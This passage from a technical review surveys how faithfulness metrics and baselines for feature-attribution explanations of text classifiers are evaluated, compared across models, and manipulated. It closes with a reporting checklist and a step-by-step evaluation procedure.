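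Kamp and colleagues attribute such preferences partly to the methods, since different methods show different preferences on the same classifier. That is reasonable, but random labels guarantee only that the data contain no signal. A network can still be more sensitive to its first token than to the others because of its pretraining, and a gradient that reflected this sensitivity would be faithful.

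They also computed comprehensiveness (removing the top token) and sufficiency (keeping only the top token) on strings of distinct punctuation marks. Their prose swaps the two definitions, but the formulas are the usual ones. For every method, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. A comprehensiveness of zero normally indicates a bad explanation, while a sufficiency of zero indicates a perfect one. Neither score distinguished the gradient, which had the strongest biases, from the other methods, because the classifier's confidence hardly changed whichever tokens were removed.

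Kamp and colleagues suggest using near-zero scores as a sign that a model has found no signal in its data. But redundancy can also produce near-zero scores. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, both words score zero even when the model relies heavily on them.

Positional bias was much weaker on a task with real cues. The texts were made by joining three sentences that all expressed a causal relation, or three that did not, in every possible order. The BERT and ModernBERT classifiers both had F1 scores above 0.98, and BERT's attributions leaned only slightly towards the last sentence. For ModernBERT on the causal texts, the bias ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a Shapley-based method.

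### Joining sentences of different classes

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, published in May 2024, get an approximate answer key from natural text. They join sentences from different classes into one text, half of them from the class to be explained. For the class "positive", a method should give positive scores to words in the positive sentences and negative scores to words in the others. The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution, adjusted for sentence length, that has the right sign for its sentence. (The printed formula leaves negative attributions negative, which would give a perfect explanation a score of 0 divided by 0 if the two sides balanced. The reported scores make sense only with absolute values.)

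They tested classifiers based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, "unknown word" reference | **0.918** | 0.830 | **0.943** |
| LIME | 0.902 | **0.852** | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Mariotti and colleagues call IG the best method overall, although LIME scored higher on IMDB. They chose IG's reference token by its TextFocus score, which helps IG a little, but IG did quite well with all five special tokens they tried. They did not try the zero vector, which they consider meaningless for text. On a network with random weights, IG scored 0.51, so its high scores depend on what the classifier has learned.

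The gradient's result here and its near-perfect precision on BERT come from different versions of the method, so they don't contradict each other. TextFocus needs signed scores, so Mariotti and colleagues average the signed entries of each gradient, and this version also did badly on planted tokens. A gradient norm could not do well on TextFocus even if it were perfectly faithful, because it would highlight "superb" and "dull" alike and place about half of its total attribution on the wrong sentences.

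The answer key also marks whole sentences rather than individual words, so a method gets full marks for highlighting "the" and "a" in the right sentences. A positive review may contain a critical remark, and a faithful method would lose marks for treating it as negative. The joined texts, with separator tokens between contradictory sentences, are unlike the single reviews the classifiers were trained on. Repeating one sentence several times in a text barely changed how its words ranked by importance (average agreement was about 0.9 out of 1). This is some reassurance about the format, but the test didn't include sentences that contradict each other.

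### More natural cues

A made-up token that always determines the label is easy for attribution methods to find, and its learned embedding may be unusual in ways that help some methods. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead planted actors' names in IMDB reviews, one in positive reviews and another in negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3 per cent of the training reviews. The GPT-2-based classifier correctly classified 84.1 per cent of positive reviews with their original actors, but 54.3 per cent when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original.

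Since the classifier still followed the review about half the time, it can't be assumed that the name should always rank first. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore tested only whether a method gives the planted name a larger score than a random name in the same review. LIME separated the two better than IG. Their own method, which traces the output of individual attention heads back to the tokens, did about as well as LIME on one measure of separation and better on another.

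Even a good shortcut detector, such as that new method, can fail on other tasks. When a model uses a whole sentence instead of a shortcut, its conclusion may accumulate at the final full stop. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method could then highlight the full stop, even though the evidence came from the words before it.

Researchers can also plant a rule without training the model. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) studied language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Delaunay instructed the models to classify a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained a code word such as "velvet". Without the rule, the probability of that answer was below 0.02. Some rules accepted any one of two or three code words, and Delaunay notes that occlusion can't capture such redundancy. KernelSHAP recovered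 the either-or relation between code words in 57.1 to 82.1 per cent of cases when it explained the probability, and in 89.3 to 100 per cent when it explained the log-odds, which keep changing after the probability has levelled off near 1. Tests with one marker per text would miss this weakness.

### Do planted tokens and deletion metrics agree?

No one has yet run both kinds of test on the same trained text classifier, but some results can be compared on the same dataset. For an LSTM on SST-2, the results partly agree. The gradient norm found only half of the planted pairs and did worse than IG and gradient times input. It also came last of the three in the recursive retraining test of Madsen and colleagues.

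For BERT and its relatives, the gradient's performance relative to IG varies between tests. The gradient found almost every planted token on SST2, far more than IG with a zero baseline. On RoBERTa, however, IG beat the gradient in the recursive test and on Zhou and Shah's comprehensiveness scores. LIME did well on both those scores and planted tokens.

Several differences could explain the disagreement over the gradient. The studies used different models, BERT and RoBERTa, and different implementations of IG. Their tests also measure different abilities. A method can find a planted token just by detecting that the classifier is highly sensitive to it, but to lower the classifier's confidence it must distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. A gradient norm can't make that distinction because it has no sign.

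## Comparing faithfulness scores between models

Some of the results so far come from BERT and others from RoBERTa, and their scores should not be compared directly. LIME can have a higher comprehensiveness on one classifier than on another without explaining that classifier better, even when the models are so simple that we know the correct attributions.

### Two linear models with perfect attributions

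Edin and colleagues compare two linear models with four features:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

At the input $(1,1,1,1)$ both models output 1. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by that feature's weight, so the weights are the correct attributions. Comprehensiveness here is the AOPC with the highest-ranked features removed first, and sufficiency the AOPC with the lowest-ranked first. With the correct rankings, the total falls after one, two, three and four removals are:

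| Model | Highest-ranked first | Comprehensiveness | Lowest-ranked first | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the second model looks better explained on both scores (lower is better for sufficiency) because it gets 70 per cent of its output from one feature.

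A wrong explanation of $f_2$ can even score higher than the right explanation of $f_1$. Suppose a method swaps the top two features of $f_2$ and removes feature 4 before feature 3. The falls are then 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.775.

Some people may prefer models that rely on few features. Edin and colleagues suggest measuring this reliance separately with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its weight more evenly. Using natural logarithms, the entropy of the weights is 1.28 for $f_1$ and 0.80 for $f_2$, and neither value depends on an explanation.

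### Interactions between features

The way a model combines its features also matters. Edin and colleagues' next two models use the logical operations OR and AND:

$$f_3(x) = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_4(x) = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4).$$

In the OR model, a pair contributes if either of its features is present. Removing feature 1 changes nothing, and the output falls by 0.7 only when feature 2 is also removed. The best order removes the first pair and then the second, with cumulative falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. In the AND model, a pair contributes only if both of its features are present. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 0.7, removing feature 3 lowers it by the other 0.3, and the last two removals change nothing.

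Searching all orders gives the lowest and highest AOPC for each model:

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (linear, spread out) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ (linear, concentrated) | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$ (OR) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$ (AND) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for the AND model has a higher comprehensiveness than the best possible ranking for the OR model.

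Other metrics probably share this problem. Edin and colleagues suspect that scores based on how many words must be removed to flip a prediction also favour models that rely on few words. Another metric, sensitivity-n, tests whether the attributions of a set of features add up to the change in output from removing the set. No explanation can fully pass this test for $x_1 \lor x_2$. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, so both attributions must be 0, but they must also add up to 1 because removing both features changes the output by 1.

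### Rescaling between the lowest and highest possible score

Edin and colleagues' remedy is normalised AOPC (NAOPC). For each model and text, they find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the words could reach, and rescale the actual score between them:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

The formula printed in their paper subtracts the highest score in the numerator, which would put every result between −1 and 0. Their algorithm subtracts the lowest score, which is correct for rescaling to between 0 and 1. The two versions' results always differ by 1, so they rank explanations identically.

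The perfect explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both have a comprehensiveness of 1. The explanation of $f_2$ with two features swapped gets $(0.775 - 0.35)/0.55 = 0.77$, so it no longer scores higher than a perfect explanation. The same rescaling applies to sufficiency, where the best score is 0.

The exact version tries all $N!$ orderings of an $N$-word text. Edin and colleagues use it only on texts of up to 12 words, because a 12-word text already has 479,001,600 orderings. But the model's output depends on which words are missing, not on the order of removal. One could therefore run the model once on each of the $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets and build the best and worst orderings from those outputs. Even this exact search is impractical for long texts, since a 20-word text would need about a million runs.

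To find these limits, Edin and colleagues use the beam search that Zhou and Shah used to find high-scoring rankings, running it once for the highest score and once for the lowest. The number of model runs grows with $B \cdot N^2$, where $B$ is the number of partial orderings the search keeps, while an ordinary AOPC needs only $N$ runs. With $B = 5$ and BERT, a 100-word text took about one minute on an A100 GPU, and a 512-token text took about ten. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and dataset.

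To choose $B$, they start from 1 and double it until the limits stop changing. A value of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG News needed 1,000, even though its texts are shorter than Yelp's. They suspect that some words in AG News affect the prediction only when several are removed together. A narrow search easily misses such groups, just as removing one feature from the OR model does not show what removing its partner would do.

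Beam search can miss the true limits, and then the range it finds is too narrow. A method that finds a better ordering than the search would get a score above 1. Madsen and colleagues found that occlusion occasionally did outperform a beam search with $B = 10$ on their faithfulness metric.

### What changed on real classifiers

Edin and colleagues tested twelve publicly available classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2. Six classify sentiment, three sort AG News articles by topic, and three judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). The eight attribution methods were attention, gradient times input, IG, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through every layer of a transformer.

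On short Yelp reviews, with a median length of five words, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for a BERT classifier. The RoBERTa model was trained on IMDB reviews and the BERT model on Yelp reviews, so the difference reflects the training data as well as the architecture.

They then compared the rankings on longer texts before and after normalisation. The table gives Kendall correlations, where 1 means the order stayed the same and −1 means it reversed.

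| Dataset | Order of models, comprehensiveness | Order of models, sufficiency | Order of methods, comprehensiveness | Order of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the order of the models more than the order of the methods. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across datasets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception, and on SST-2 the two correlations for comprehensiveness are nearly equal. The most extreme result, 0.25 on AG News, comes from only three classifiers, so swapping one pair changes a ranking considerably.

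Normalisation changes the order of methods little because all the methods share the same two limits on any one text, so rescaling can't reorder them there. Rescaling can still reorder their averages, because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Suppose method P beats method Q by 0.05 on a text with a range of 0.1, and Q beats P by 0.10 on a text with a range of 0.6. Q has the better raw average. After normalisation, P leads by 0.50 on the first text and trails by 0.17 on the second, so P has the better average.

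That may not be an improvement, since a narrow range can mean that the classifier hardly reacted to any removal. In the extreme case, a linear model with four equal weights of 0.25 has an AOPC of 0.625 for every ordering, so its normalised score is 0 divided by 0. Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for ranking methods on a single model, though they acknowledge they didn't test enough models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

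Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same data. Every other method also did worse on the RoBERTa classifier. Edin and colleagues suggest that this classifier violates assumptions the methods share, such as the assumption that features act independently.

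The OR and AND models show how this could happen. The exact Shapley values are $(0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15)$ for both models, so both rankings remove the first pair before the second. This is the best possible order for the OR model and gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 1. For the AND model, the falls in output are 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0, which give an AOPC of 0.85 and a normalised score of only 0.73. Removing one feature from each pair first would score higher. With sufficiency, the AND model gets the perfect score of 0 and the OR model gets 0.27. The Shapley values are correct in both cases, so a gap between two models' normalised scores is still not proof that one has less faithful explanations.

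### Eleven published comparisons

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compare AOPC scores between models. They fall into four groups:

- Models that learn to explain their predictions: *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility* (2024) and *Improve Interpretability of Neural Networks via Sparse Contrastive Coding* (2022).
- A new architecture: *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (2023).
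- New ways of training: *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020), *Enjoy the Salience* (2021), *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement and Explanation Guided Training* (2023) and *IvRA* (2024).
- Analyses of explanations under different conditions: *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022), *EvalAttAI* (2023) and Hase and colleagues' study of out-of-distribution inputs.

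The third group is the most vulnerable to this problem, because a typical claim there is that a new training method makes a classifier easier to explain. Training could raise the score just by making the classifier rely on fewer words, as $f_2$ does.

Edin and colleagues did not recompute the results of these studies, so nobody yet knows how many of the conclusions would change. Their correlations suggest that this depends on the metric. On the three sentiment datasets, the order of models by comprehensiveness stayed mostly the same after normalisation (correlations of 0.87 to 0.93), while the order by sufficiency was much less stable (0.43 to 0.72).

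### What a classifier predicts when most words are missing

Unlike the toy models, real classifiers may not respond sensibly to removed features, and two classifiers can respond in different ways. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. They ranked the tokens with IG and replaced them one at a time with "unknown word" tokens until the prediction changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens replaced, so higher is supposedly better. A text whose prediction never changes contributes zero.

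Each cell gives the result for BERT and then for RoBERTa:

| | SST-2 | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score on ordinary texts | 91.0 / 92.0 | 90.3 / 90.7 | 83.6 / 83.0 | 65.0 / 74.6 |
| Fidelity | 49.1 / 45.5 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 67.8 / 72.2 |
| Predictions that never changed (%) | 35.0 / 35.5 | 9.0 / 86.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 5.5 / 14.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate on the Wikipedia comments, which they classify as toxic or not, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91 per cent of the comments are inoffensive. Removing words from an inoffensive comment will hardly ever make it toxic, so a good classifier should usually keep its prediction, as RoBERTa did. BERT changed its prediction on 91 per cent of the texts, so it probably classified many blanked-out inoffensive comments as toxic, and this mistake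 largely explains its higher score.

Nearly all of the gap comes from texts whose prediction never changed. Without them, the average fidelity works out to about 33 for BERT and 84 for RoBERTa, which reverses the comparison. This comparison isn't fair either, because the remaining texts differ between the models. RoBERTa's may be mostly toxic comments that become harmless when a word or two is removed.

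The same thing can happen on a single text. A sentiment classifier was about 99 per cent confident that "The beautiful images and solemn words" was positive. IG ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, which seems reasonable, and replacing them lowered the confidence to 71.7 per cent. Replacing two more words then raised it to 94.8 per cent. The prediction stayed positive throughout, so this explanation gets a fidelity of zero. The late rise in confidence would also lower its AOPC.

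Crothers and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar input. They averaged the network's internal representations of each text and found that these averages moved further from the original data as they replaced more tokens. On SST-2, where texts average about 12 tokens, replacing two moved them well outside the original data. RoBERTa's representations of the Wikipedia comments moved less than BERT's, which may be why its predictions were steadier.

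They also point out that masking can resemble an adversarial attack, a change to an input that flips the prediction without changing the correct answer. Their example is a news item about a recall vote in Venezuela, which BERT correctly classified as world news. An attack that replaced "vote" with "election" made BERT classify it as business news, and so did masking "vote". The first result normally counts as a weakness of the classifier, while the second raises its faithfulness score.

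Earlier work had suggested that training on such attacks makes classifiers easier to explain, and that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers on mixtures of ordinary and attacked texts, used IG as the attribution method throughout, and concluded that the effect on fidelity was inconsistent. On ordinary test texts, though, fidelity rose in all sixteen cases on the two comment datasets and changed by less than four points in all sixteen cases on the other two. For RoBERTa on Civil Comments, it rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the attack. One possible explanation is that the training changed what the classifiers predict for garbled comments.

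Crothers and colleagues therefore propose calling such scores "sensitivity to iterative masking", and they advise against using them to compare how interpretable two models are. They still consider the scores useful for comparing explanations of the same model.

### Raising the score on purpose

Hsia and colleagues exploited this freedom deliberately. They trained a second BERT model to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only the words that an explanation selected, or contains everything except those words. For the incomplete texts, it also identifies the label that the explanation was for. They put this detector in front of an ordinary classifier:

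1. If the text looks complete, the ordinary classifier handles it, and the prediction and explanation stay as they were.
2. If the text looks like the selected words alone, the system reports a confidence of 1 in the original label.
3. If the selected words seem to be missing, it reports a confidence of 0 in that label.

For the invented film review, the confidence on "a and film" would drop from 0.55 to 0, and comprehensiveness would rise from 0.40 to 0.95, even though the explanation would still be "superb" and "moving".

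The real results are nearly as extreme. These are comprehensiveness scores, with the top 10 per cent of words as the explanation:

| Explanation | Movies, before | Movies, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| IG | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The F1 score on complete texts did not change for these two datasets and fell by at most 1.5 points for three others. The comprehensiveness of random explanations also rose, from 0.10 to 0.75 on MultiRC, where LIME without the detector scored 0.31.

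Sufficiency had less room to improve. If $c$ is the confidence on the full text, comprehensiveness can't exceed $c$ and sufficiency (with the sign reversed so that higher is better) can't exceed $1 - c$, so their sum can't exceed 1. With LIME on BoolQ, the detector raised the sum from 0.16 to 1.00.

The trick works because comprehensiveness depends on two outputs, $f(x)$ and $f(x \setminus r)$, and users normally see only the first. Two models can agree on every complete text and differ in any way on texts with missing words. If a detector can tell complete texts from those with missing words, comprehensiveness can take any value from $c - 1$ to $c$ without changing the model's outputs on real reviews.

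The modified system does depend on the selected words in the sense that its confidence collapses without them, so 0.89 is the correct score if faithfulness just means predicting the effects of removal. But most people care about faithfulness because they want to learn how the classifier handles the texts it was built for, and a score defined this way needn't show that. The definition also creates a problem for explanations made by removing words. Hsia and colleagues' system passes on the original classifier's explanation, but someone who ran LIME on the whole system would be querying it with incomplete texts and might get quite different attributions.

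If a leaderboard lets entrants submit their own classifiers, a high score may reflect only how those classifiers treat fragments. This can happen without cheating, as the effects of adversarial training on Civil Comments show. If the organisers supply one fixed classifier, entrants can't add a detector, but they can still search directly for the ranking with the best score.

### Inflating EVAL-X, and a reply

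Hsia and colleagues also inflated scores on EVAL-X, even though its separate evaluator learns from randomly masked texts and the entrant doesn't control it. Their simplest method highlights the words in the text that are most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier predicted, without examining how the classifier reached that prediction.

| Words highlighted | EVAL-X accuracy (%) |
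|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 83.7 |
| 20 | 89.4 |
| 100 | 92.4 |

The classifier itself was 92.5 per cent accurate on these film reviews. Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of more than 10 per cent as a sign that an explanation merely encodes the label, so ten words were just enough to avoid detection. Someone with access to the evaluator could do even better by searching each review for a single word that makes the evaluator output the desired label.

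In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) reply with a more precise account of what EVAL-X can detect. They call an explanation "encoding" if the choice of which features to show carries information about the label beyond what the values of those features provide. They prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding if the score uses log-probabilities. But they also prove that an encoding explanation can score higher than a non-encoding one.

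Their example has three features $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ 90 per cent of the time, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ 90 per cent of the time. An explanation that shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$ is encoding, because it uses $c$ without showing it. These are the scores of an ideal evaluator:

| Features shown | Accuracy | Average log-probability of the label |
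|---|---|---|
| All three | 90% | −0.33 |
| $a$ or $b$, depending on $c$ | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | 50% | −0.69 |

The encoding explanation scores better than every explanation that always shows the same single feature. On accuracy, one of the measures Hsia and colleagues used, it ties with showing every feature, and only the log-probability differs between the two. The theorem is therefore compatible with the successful attack, especially since people usually want short explanations, which may be unable to reach the best possible score.

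Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, that also accounts for how much the choice of features reveals about the label, and they prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. This addresses label information hidden in that choice, but it doesn't establish whether the classifier used the highlighted words. An explanation that always highlights the same predictive word would not be encoding, even if the classifier ignored that word.

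### What masked training and normalisation leave unrepaired

Hase et al. and Madsen et al. train classifiers on masked texts, which partly answers the objection that such texts are unfamiliar input. The classifier learns to make the best prediction it can from the remaining words, so two classifiers trained this way have less room to disagree on incomplete texts.

The clearest evidence comes from texts in which every token is masked, leaving only their length. On these texts, a sensible classifier should do at least as well as always choosing the most common label. Madsen and colleagues found that RoBERTa did worse than this after ordinary fine-tuning but reached it after masked fine-tuning. When scores measure a fall in performance, masked fine-tuning therefore at least gives the fall a similar, known end point across models.

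Hsia and colleagues think it still has to be shown that removing the unfamiliarity makes the metrics useful. Their detector could also be placed in front of a classifier that had received masked training, so this remedy depends on developers being honest. Masked training also doesn't put scores on a common scale. The linear models $f_1$ and $f_2$ have no trouble with missing features, yet their perfect explanations score 0.75 and 0.90. Comparing two classifiers therefore also requires normalising their scores.

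Normalisation has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for why masking changes the classifier's confidence. The search for the highest AOPC looks for the sequence of masks that lowers confidence most, but confidence may fall because the text has become strange. Edin and colleagues used the end-of-text token as the filler for GPT-2 and found that the model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency were similar on SNLI. They suspect that an end-of-text token in the middle of a sentence disturbs the model whichever word it replaces. Normalisation also doesn't protect against a detector like Hsia and colleagues'. If the system's confidence dropped to zero at every step of the submitted ranking, that ranking would reach the upper limit and get a normalised score of 1.

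The choice of filler matters as much as before. In the earlier linear example with three features and two fillers, the best order for each filler gets a normalised score of 1.00 with that filler and 0.25 with the other.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* treats two metrics as equivalent if one can be obtained from the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding another number. Both numbers may depend on the text and the model but not on the explanation. Normalised AOPC is related to AOPC in this way, so the two metrics rank explanations in the same order for a given text and model. Normalised AOPC also depends on the same choices as AOPC about which words to remove and what to put in their place.

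## How to choose and report a baseline and a metric

Many researchers leave these choices to their software's defaults. The table below includes the IG defaults from Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page and, for the Xplique library, from DEEL-AI's page of the same name. Quantus, BEExAI and PnPXAI are toolkits that compute metrics, and ferret both explains and scores text classifiers. The information for Inseq, which explains text-generation models, comes from a maintainer's undated reply to the GitHub user JanAthmer, so the current version may differ.

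| Toolkit | What the setting controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Reference input of IG | Zero |
| DEEL-AI's Xplique | Reference input of IG | Zero |
| Inseq | Reference input of IG and filler of occlusion | "Unknown word" token |
| ferret | Reference input of IG | Padding tokens |
| ferret | Replacement rule for comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Deletion or mask token, depending on a switch |
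| Quantus | Replacement rule for pixel flipping, a deletion test | Black |
| BEExAI | Replacement rule for comprehensiveness | Zero, with 30 per cent of the features removed |
| PnPXAI | Replacement rule for a correlation metric | Zero |

A "zero" baseline can mean either the zero embedding vector or token ID 0, the first entry in the model's vocabulary. The zero vector probably gives IG the same ranking as gradient times input on BERT. Captum's helper for building text baselines uses token ID 0 by default, and its documentation mentions padding as a typical choice. ID 0 is the padding token for BERT, the start-of-text token for RoBERTa, and an exclamation mark for GPT-2, so the same line of code can give IG a different baseline for each model.

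A single ferret run can also involve three baselines. IG starts from padding tokens, and comprehensiveness may use mask tokens. Another metric, which compares the attributions with the effects of removing one token at a time, always deletes the token when the model classifies whole texts. *ferret* (2022), which introduced the toolkit, found SHAP the most consistent method in case studies on sentiment and hate speech. Anyone who plans to rely on that result for a similar classifier could easily rerun the comparison with and without mask tokens.

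The toolkits warn users about this choice. Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* shows a warning that one metric is likely to be sensitive to the replacement value, and Quantus' front page uses pixel replacement as its example of a setting that influences the ranking of methods. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* tells users to choose the reference carefully for IG, LIME, occlusion and several other methods. For infidelity, Captum requires users to supply the function that changes the input. This seems better than a default with a warning, because users can't skip the decision without noticing.

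Some research on baselines also relies on defaults. Picard and colleagues ran every attribution method in Xplique with its default settings. If Xplique's default reference for IG was already zero at the time, IG started from zero under all 11 replacement rules. Their rankings would then show how the replacement rule affects IG with a zero reference, but not how IG would have ranked with another reference.

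### A reporting checklist and its gap

Sarpong and Commey published a checklist in July 2026 for studies that use additive attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not as an agreed standard. Its ten items fall into three groups:

- The question: the model and the exact output under explanation (for instance a probability or the raw score behind it), what counts as a feature and whether scores keep their signs, and the reference input.
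- The method: what "absent" means, the path or sampling scheme, which mathematical properties the method has, and the number of steps or samples, with random seeds.
- The evidence: a check that the attributions change when someone randomises the model's weights or training labels, at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the reference input well, but it doesn't require researchers to report what the faithfulness metric puts in place of removed features. One of the two worked examples, IG on an ImageNet classifier, specifies a blurred reference image and 200 steps, then reports an insertion score of 0.74 without saying what the insertion curve started from. Yet their survey notes that insertion and deletion curves depend on this choice. They also recommend Quantus for computing such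 metrics, so a researcher could complete all ten items and still use a black filler without knowing it.

The other example, a credit-risk model, does better on this point because it reports its infidelity of 0.012 together with the noise used to compute it, but it omits the stability metric that the checklist requires. Neither example gives the score of a random ranking, so readers can't tell whether 0.74 or 0.012 is good.

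A short note could supply the missing details, which are the replacement rule, the share of features removed, whether higher or lower scores are better, and the comparison methods. For example, the note could read "Comprehensiveness (higher is better), top 20 per cent of words replaced with the mask token; random ranking 0.11."

### Where the published advice conflicts

Liu and colleagues advise starting with a definition of importance and deriving the metric from it. This works well when people already know what kind of change matters to them. A team worried about small malicious edits would measure the effect of small shifts, and a team that wants to know which words a decision depended on would erase words. But the definition doesn't determine what should replace the erased words. Liu and colleagues use zero vectors, which disturb BERT more than mask tokens do.

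Hase and colleagues recommend using mask tokens or attention masks, and preferably training the model on masked texts first. This suits developers who are still training a BERT-like classifier and will deploy the result. An auditor can't train on masked texts, because retraining would replace the model under audit. Mask tokens and attention masks don't suit every architecture either, since both made most film reviews unfamiliar to Gemma.

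Picard and colleagues instead fit the filler to the network, which is an option for image models that can't be retrained. They also require the filler to be independent of the image. This conflicts with Sarpong and Commey, who say the principled solution is to keep altered inputs close to real data, for example with a generative model, although that model then needs validating too. As the husky example showed, realistic fillers suit questions about what a feature adds to the rest of the input, but not questions about whether the model used it. Picard and colleagues don't trust current fillers of this kind, but they don't rule out reliable ones in future.

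They require an input made entirely of filler to produce nearly equal raw scores for all classes, arguing that it contains no evidence for any of them. A researcher can easily test this on text by running a classifier on a row of mask tokens. But the scores should not be equal if the data is unbalanced. If 9 per cent of comments are toxic, a classifier with no evidence should give "toxic" a probability of about 0.09, not 0.5. Their own filler leaves the constant terms of the last layer in place, and those terms can encode this difference in class frequency.

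Bastings and colleagues avoid using a filler in the metric by planting the kind of shortcut they want to find. This is probably the best choice for debugging a specific suspected fault. The result may not apply to other faults, and Sarpong and Commey say the protocol's main limitation is that the planted shortcut must match the suspected one.

Zhou and Shah recommend searching for the ranking with the best score. That makes sense if the metric measures exactly what the user wants to know. For example, a moderator might want the smallest set of words whose deletion would change a decision, and could search for that set directly instead of choosing between LIME and IG. For other purposes, their advice conflicts with that of Bastings and colleagues, whose planted shortcuts provide a standard that doesn't depend on the metric.

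The choice should also depend on how harmful different mistakes would be. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list in which every item affects the decision. The scientist has time to read a longer list and discard false leads, but doesn't want to miss a real one. It would be sensible to test the applicant's few highest-ranked features one by one, whereas for the scientist it matters more how far down the ranking one must go to find every relevant feature.

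### A procedure

The steps below put the decisions that depend on the purpose first, before anyone has seen a score.

1. State the question and the altered input that it implies. "Did the classifier need this word?" implies a text without the word, while "Would another word have had the same effect?" implies a text with a substitute. If the question clearly favours one replacement rule, name it now as the main rule.
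2. Record the reference input and the replacement rule separately, even if both are the mask token. Give the actual token or vector, because "baseline: default" may mean something else in the next version of the software.
3. Give every method the same choice of reference inputs. If IG may start from either padding or mask tokens, LIME should be able to use both as fillers. Choose between them on texts that do not appear in the final comparison. (IG needs a reference as long as the text, so it has no equivalent of LIME with deleted words. That version of LIME belongs on a separate line.)
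4. Score every method under several replacement rules. Deletion, a special token and ordinary words from other texts make a reasonable set, because they disturb a classifier in different ways. At least one rule should differ from every method's reference input, since a match can be enough to win.
5. Include a random ranking and the best ranking that a search can find, and compute both separately for each rule.
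6. When comparing models, normalise the scores, because the range of possible scores differs between models.
7. Report how far the rankings change between rules, for instance as each method's best and worst rank. Give the uncertainty of the differences between methods over texts. If the claim is about a type of classifier and not one trained copy, repeat the test with several training seeds.
8. If the order reverses by more than the uncertainty, do not name an overall winner. A study that named a main rule in step 1 can still say which method did best under that rule, as long as it reports the reversal too.

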